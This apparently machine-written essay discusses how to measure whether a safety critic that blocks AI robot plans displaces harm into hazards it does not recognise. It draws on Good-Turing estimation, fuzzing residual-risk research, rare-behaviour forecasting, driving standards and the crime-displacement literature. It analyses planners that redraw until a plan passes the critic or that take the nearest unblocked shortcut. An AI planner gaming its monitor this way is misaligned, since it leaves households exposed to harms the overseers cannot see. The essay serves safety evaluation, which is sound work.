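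Two very different detectors should share fewer errors. One could be a language model that reads plans, and the other a set of sensors for smoke, heat and broken glass. But neither is likely to detect that the robot used the same knife on raw chicken and salad.

### Estimating how many incidents will be of a new kind

Even a complete count of past harm leaves open whether the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimator, a statistical method from the 1950s, answers this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a company has records of 500 incidents and 12 kinds of hazard appear only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about

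12 / 500 = 2.4%

This works because an incident picked at random from the 500 can stand in for the next one, which hasn't happened yet. The picked incident's kind will be missing from the other 499 only if it is one of the 12 kinds that appeared once.

The 2.4% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure how many kinds remain undiscovered or how dangerous they are. Chao's lower bound estimates the number of undiscovered kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to machine-learning systems, mentions it as a tool that ecologists use for unseen species. The usual formula squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If six kinds had appeared twice, there would be at least about 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 kinds still to find. *Blind-Spot Mass* also counts situations that have appeared too rarely for a system to handle them reliably. This count would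 be useful for critics, since one example of a hazard may not be enough to train a critic to recognise it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect at a chosen level of confidence. With 500 incidents and 95% confidence, that error is about 23 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound and the actual error will usually be much smaller, but a company shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 2.4% and 3%.

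The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If they treat cutting salad after raw chicken and cutting it after raw fish as two kinds of hazard, each may appear once and raise the estimate, but neither counts as new if they call both contamination. The method also can't account for hazards that cause illnesses nobody traces to the robot, because those illnesses never enter the records.

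Software testers use the same method to decide when to stop looking for bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats reaching a new part of a program's code like discovering a new species. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how this gives an estimate of the chance of finding a vulnerability, even when testers have found none. A test can reveal a new bug only if it does something new, so the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. A robot company with no recorded accidents could similarly count new combinations of objects and actions, although a familiar combination can still become dangerous if a child walks in.

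One test often reaches many new elements of a program at once, which can make the estimate useless. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th test enters a part of the program that no earlier test had reached. The number of elements seen only once rises from four to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such element, which gives three out of 100, or 3%. Across eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the standard method's. A company whose incident reports list several hazards each should likewise count reports instead of hazards.

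### When the search changes

Good-Turing assumes that each new incident comes from the same source as the old ones. Many software-testing tools break this assumption by design. They randomly change a program's inputs, keep the inputs that reach new code, and change those further, so their chance of reaching a particular bug can increase as testing continues.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for unchanging tests substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the tests adapt, an error they call adaptive bias. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

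Correcting for the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for adaptive testing. One gave estimates that were at least 100 times too low on every program and more than 1,000 times too low on average. The other two were typically about 30 and 70 times too high. Overestimates waste testing time, but that is much less dangerous than wrongly believing that few bugs remain.

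A household planner also changes when it learns from rejections or when developers add rules to its critic. Earlier incidents reflect the hazards of the old system. If the planner avoids hot pans but now uses unfamiliar cleaning products, the old 2.4% figure could be much too low. This bias may be smaller than in software testing, because testing tools are built to look for new behaviour and household planners usually aren't. Nobody seems to have measured the bias for robots.

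The simplest remedy is to leave the planner and critic unchanged while collecting a sample, and to collect a new sample after each update. Even then, testers who recalculate the estimate after every incident may stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can decide when to stop as the results come in.

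### Forecasting rare instances of a known harm

Some familiar harms are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. A request that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will nearly always look safe when tried once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so in one attempt.

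They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 household requests leads to a harmful plan once in 10,000 attempts, or 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and they assume it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, to −2.25 at 10,000 requests and about −1.69 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore produce a harmful plan about 2% of the time.

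Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A developer could use such forecasts as a warning that a small test has missed something, but they are not accurate enough to certify that a robot is safe.

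The forecast also needs somebody to define the harm in advance, so it can't reveal a new kind of hazard. If the judge doesn't recognise contaminated food, every request will appear to have no chance of producing it, and the forecast will be zero. The experiments drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but a family will start making different requests when it gets a new baby or a pressure cooker.

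Other methods are designed to produce rare harms more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, collecting its harmful outputs, and adjusting for how unlikely the original model was to produce them. This should need far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. By contrast, OpenAI's simulations of how people will use its models become too coarse once a behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). For a household robot, a developer could train an unsafe planner to produce plans that the critic admits but that cause accidents. But it would mostly produce the dangers its training had rewarded.

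### Unknown hazards in driving

Car makers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. ISO 21448, an international standard for assisted and automated driving, covers dangers that arise from the limits of a system's design. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. One aim of the standard is to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown.

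A critic can miss a hazard that counts as known under the standard. Everybody who cooks may know that raw chicken contaminates a knife, but a critic can still fail to flag it. A robot company that adopted the standard's categories would therefore also need to record which known hazards its critic can detect.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that the number of hazardous situations is a poor measure of risk, because the situations differ in frequency and severity of harm. Under the standard, developers evaluate known hazards directly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The studies of robot critics described earlier mostly evaluate only known hazards. The standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but gives no method for measuring how many hazardous situations there are or how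 often they occur.

The standard also requires monitoring after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. A household robot company could do the same by continuing its random audits after the robots go on sale. Suppose it released a robot because fewer than 1% of admitted plans seemed harmful, and auditors then found eight harmful plans in the next 300 they checked. If the true rate were 1%, an audit of that size would find eight or more only about once in 80 or 90 tries, so the company should assume that its estimate was too low or that the robot's work had changed.

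## Testing whether the critic caused harm to move

Auditors examining the admitted plans in the household example would find unrecognised hazards in 6.1% of them, whether the robot drops blocked tasks or redraws until a plan passes. But over 1,000 tasks, the robot carries out 45 of these hazardous plans if it drops blocked tasks and about 61 if it redraws. With no critic it would carry out 50, so the critic reduces this kind of harm when the robot drops tasks but increases it when the robot redraws. Telling the two cases apart requires running the same tasks without the blocking and counting the harm per task.

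### Recording verdicts, then blocking

The experiment has two arms, or sets of runs to compare. In the recording arm, software logs the critic's verdict on each plan, but the robot carries out the plan regardless. In the blocking arm, the critic can stop a plan, and the planner then has to replace it. Everything else stays the same, including the tasks, object positions and the planner's instructions. An independent check identifies any harm in both arms and classifies it by kind and severity.

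Keeping the critic on in the recording arm is better than removing it, because the log shows which plans it would have blocked. An experimenter can use the log to identify the kinds of hazard the critic recognises, meaning those it flags more often than harmless plans. The experimenter should do this on a separate batch of tasks, before comparing the arms. If there are 20 kinds of hazard and the critic affects none of them, about one will still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level by chance, and an experimenter who classified the hazards afterwards could easily pick that one as the place where the harm went.

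The recording arm lets a robot take actions that the critic flags as dangerous, so it should be run in a simulator. The rule-based software in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* could serve as the independent check, but each task would need at least two kinds of danger. In the knife task described earlier, the danger condition covers only a knife left near a child. If a critic stopped the planner from leaving it there, the software would have no other harm to count.

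None of the studies of robot critics described earlier included this whole experiment. Several compared a planner with and without a checker, as Wu and colleagues did with their logic software, but didn't separately count the kinds of harm the checker didn't detect.

### The relocation ratio

The experiment's main result is the relocation ratio, which is the rise in harm from unrecognised hazards divided by the fall in harm from recognised ones. For the household robot that draws a new plan when one is blocked, harm from unrecognised hazards rose by 1.08 percentage points and harm from recognised ones fell by 17.3, a ratio of about 1/16.

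The inverse of the ratio is the relative severity at which the critic stops reducing total harm. Suppose a plan with an unrecognised hazard does s times as much harm as one with a recognised hazard. Blocking then removes 17.3 units of harm per 100 tasks and adds 1.08 × s, and these are equal when s is about 16.

The ratio can also be negative, which means that harm from unrecognised hazards fell. For the robot that drops blocked tasks, it is −5 / 180, or −1/36. If the critic barely reduces harm from recognised hazards, the ratio is unreliable, because a small random change in the denominator can make it enormous. Experimenters should publish the changes in harm from recognised and unrecognised hazards separately.

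A single value of s also doesn't show differences in severity, and some cases of food poisoning are mild while others are fatal. Criminologists have the same difficulty with burglaries and murders. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) discusses adding severity weights to a test that sums changes in crime instead of dividing them. In the household, if each unrecognised hazard counted ten times as much as a recognised one, the critic would remove 173 units of harm per 1,000 tasks and add 108, for a net reduction of 65. People will disagree about the weights, so the unweighted counts at each level of severity are worth publishing too.

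### How many plans the test needs

Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't there. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks that end in harm in the two arms, each arm then needs about this many plans:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With 80% power and a 5% significance level, a study needs about 7,000 plans in each arm to detect the rise in unrecognised hazards from 5.0% to 6.1%, but only about 50 in each arm to detect the fall in recognised hazards from 20% to 2.7%. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a critic prevents the harm it recognises, yet more than 100 times too small to detect the harm it moves to hazards it does not recognise.

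Criminologists ran into this problem long ago. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that conventional studies are probably poor at detecting displaced crime, partly because their designers do everything they can to detect the programme's main effect.

Most robot benchmarks are far too small to test whether harm moved. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios, and the test of SafeGate in simulated homes had 30. Even a study with 300 plans in each arm would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the household's rise. Unrecognised hazards would have to more than double, from 5% to about 11%, before a study of that size could reliably detect the increase. That increase would be a relocation ratio of over one to three, so a study of 300 tasks could find no significant rise even if a substantial amount of harm had moved.

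According to *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, earlier planning benchmarks typically have about 2,000 tasks or fewer. A test with 2,000 plans per arm has only about a one in three chance of detecting the rise. The paper's benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks, which would be enough if they contained suitable combinations of hazards.

Running the same tasks in both arms can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed, but only if the arms share more than the requests. In the household example, every task has the same mix of safe and dangerous drafts, so if the planner writes new drafts for each arm, a task's result in one arm does not help predict its result in the other. The experimenter then still needs about 7,000 tasks.

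A better method is to save the planner's first draft for each task and use it in both arms. The critic admits 74% of first drafts, and those tasks end identically in both arms, so the arms can differ, by chance or otherwise, only on the other 26%. Per 1,000 tasks, about 16 would gain an unrecognised hazard when the planner replaces the first draft, and about five would lose one. A test that compares these two numbers needs about 1,400 tasks, a fifth as many as before. The experimenter also has fewer plans to judge, since most appear in both arms.

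The arms can share saved first drafts only if the critic doesn't influence those drafts. If the planner was trained with the critic, or its instructions mention one, the first drafts may already differ, and each arm needs its own. Running each of 300 tasks several times would produce more data but reveal little about other tasks.

Even a test of the right size leaves a wide margin of error. If it measured the expected rise of 1.08 points, the 95% range would run from about 0.3 to 1.8 points, and the severity at which the critic stops helping could be anywhere from about 9 to 54. Changes in rare, severe harms are even harder to detect. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 plans to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 plans per arm if the arms didn't share drafts.

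### Three ways to isolate the cause

A rise in unrecognised harm in the blocking arm shows that blocking caused it, but not how. The planner might draw another typical plan, or something in the system might steer it towards dangers the critic does not flag. Three variations of the experiment help distinguish these explanations.

**Withholding a hazard.** The experimenter removes one kind of hazard, such as food contamination, from the critic's instructions. The simulator still counts contamination, so the experimenter can measure a hazard the critic was not told to look for.

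A language-model critic may flag contaminated food anyway, because it learned about the risks of raw chicken in training. The experimenter therefore has to confirm, on separate plans, that the critic now flags plans involving contamination no more often than harmless ones. If it still flags them more often, software could overrule any block whose only stated reason is contamination.

The experimenter can compare the result with blind redrawing, which would produce about 16 contaminated plans in every 260 replacements if all the household's unrecognised hazards were contamination. If the experimenter found 40, the relocation ratio would be about one to five, and something would be steering the planner towards contamination. If the experimenter found only three, contamination would have fallen, since the critic blocked five contaminated drafts by accident. Perhaps a rejection makes the planner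 more careful in general.

This test may underestimate how much harm moves to blind spots that the two models share. The planner probably knows about contamination too, and a planner that avoids a hazard unprompted will rarely turn to it after a block. It can't deliberately avoid a hazard that neither model understands. Repeating the test with a different kind of hazard withheld each time would at least show whether the result depends on which one is chosen.

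To test the effect of raising the search budget, the experimenter has the planner write, say, 100 candidates for each task and saves them all. The same pool can supply searches of 1, 10, 30 or 100 candidates in both arms. In the recording arm, the robot carries out the highest-scoring candidate regardless of the critic's verdict. Wachi and colleagues note that their analysis also covers choosing between whole action sequences if the candidates come independently from a fixed planner, so it would apply to such a pool.

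Detecting a large effect would take few plans. In the earlier example where every hazard saves time, unrecognised hazards rise from 18.9% of tasks to 33.9% when the critic starts blocking in a search of ten candidates. About 130 plans per arm would be enough to detect that increase, even with separate drafts.

DESPITE would also help the experimenter predict where harm should appear. For each task, it records how many more actions the safe reference plan takes than the unsafe one. More models tended to fail on safety in tasks where the safe plan took more steps. If the robot's score rewards short plans, search should move harm mainly into these tasks. The same score should favour safety in tasks where the safe plan is shorter, for example when food is already hot and the robot only has to serve it.

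**Giving or hiding reasons.** After the critic blocks a plan, the planner receives the reason in some runs and only an instruction to try again in others. The runs that include the reason are chosen at random, which Choi and colleagues' study of warnings did not do. A third group of runs could give the planner a wrong reason, to measure how much a mistaken explanation worsens the results.

Neither side has made predictions this specific, but these predictions follow fairly directly from each view. In the table, contamination is the hazard withheld from the critic.

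| Change to the experiment | If blocking mainly removes harm | If planners turn to the nearest plan that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold contamination | Contamination falls, or rises no more than under blind redrawing | Contamination rises well above that level, mostly where it serves the same purpose as the blocked plan |
| Compare more candidates | The relocation ratio stays low | The ratio rises with the number of candidates |
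| Give reasons | Recognised hazards fall further and contamination doesn't rise | Recognised hazards fall further but contamination rises |

The results might be mixed. A planner that doesn't look for loopholes could pass the withheld-hazard test, and a search that picks the quickest of its plans could still move a great deal of harm to hazards the critic doesn't flag.

### What happens when police concentrate on one place

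Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. If police concentrate on one street, burglars may move to the next one, which criminologists call displacement. Nearby streets may also become safer, which they call a diffusion of benefits.

Bowers and Johnson (2003) developed the weighted displacement quotient to measure such movement, starting with burglaries of homes. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula:

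(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the target area, B the number nearby, and C the number in a comparison area where policing stays the same. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 on the target streets, rise from 80 to 90 nearby, and fall from 200 to 180 in the comparison area. The quotient is −0.6, so displacement cancelled 60% of the benefit. If burglaries in the comparison area had stayed at 200, the quotient would have been −0.25. Because they fell by 10% there, they should have fallen nearby too, so the rise from 80 to 90 understates the displacement.

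A negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means that the benefit spread, the reverse of the signs in the relocation ratio. The two measures are otherwise similar, with the recording arm serving as the comparison area.

Cahill applied the quotient to five public housing sites during rebuilding, counting crimes in rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around them. At the two sites in Washington, D.C., the benefits consistently spread to the surrounding area. In Milwaukee the results were mixed, and some of the quotients pointed to displacement. An analyst who chose the ring and the period after seeing the data could have reported either displacement or a spread of benefits there. Someone running a robot experiment could do the same by choosing the hazard categories after seeing the data.

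The best-known review is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, breaks down the results by what offenders might have changed:

| What offenders might change | Times checked | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
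|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, displacement and the spread of benefits were about equally common, but that balance depends on the studies of place. In the other four rows combined, researchers found displacement in 28% of checks and a spread of benefits in 17%. A planner that swaps a fire hazard for contaminated food is more like an offender who changes the type of offence than one who moves to another place, so the overall figures are probably too reassuring when applied to robots.

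These percentages show how often displacement appeared, not how large it was. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of size, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also notes that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident conclusion, and that the review left out studies of targeted police tactics, although some of the measures included police work.

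The main evidence on concentrated policing itself comes from *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* by Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019). Of the 78 tests they reviewed, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. They concluded that benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than crime was to move there. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, an earlier review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), came to a similar conclusion.

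*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a very large experiment in Bogotá that found the opposite. Working with the researchers, the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring streets, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction of more than 2 to 3%. There were signs that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city. The researchers suggest that crimes with a lasting motive move more easily than crimes of passion.

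That distinction is useful for robots because the motive for a task can last after a critic blocks the plan. If the plan was to make lunch, somebody still wants lunch. Guerette also expects displaced offenders to prefer places, targets and methods close to the ones they know, although he warns that there is little evidence for this yet. The pattern he expects closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy.

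The comparison with crime fails in several ways, some of which could make a filter less likely to reduce total harm and others more likely. Guerette points out that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, but a robot that has to keep planning until a plan passes can't give up. Criminologists also explain the spread of benefits partly by offenders overestimating how far the police presence extends. If a planner starts every task afresh, past rejections can't make its later plans more cautious. However, unlike a burglar, who profits from the crime, a planner gains nothing from contaminating a salad unless its score rewards the shortcut.

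Crime figures also average over many offenders with different habits, whereas a robot company may install the same planner in every home. If that planner tends to replace one danger with another, it will do so in all of them.

Both kinds of study can miss shifts to offences that victims rarely report or police rarely detect. Guerette gives internet fraud and shoplifting as examples, and says the reviews may undercount displacement for this reason. In policing experiments, extra patrols on one street can also push crime into the streets that researchers are using for comparison, which complicated the analysis in Bogotá. Robot experimenters have a large advantage here, because nothing a robot does in one copy of a simulated kitchen can affect the other copy.
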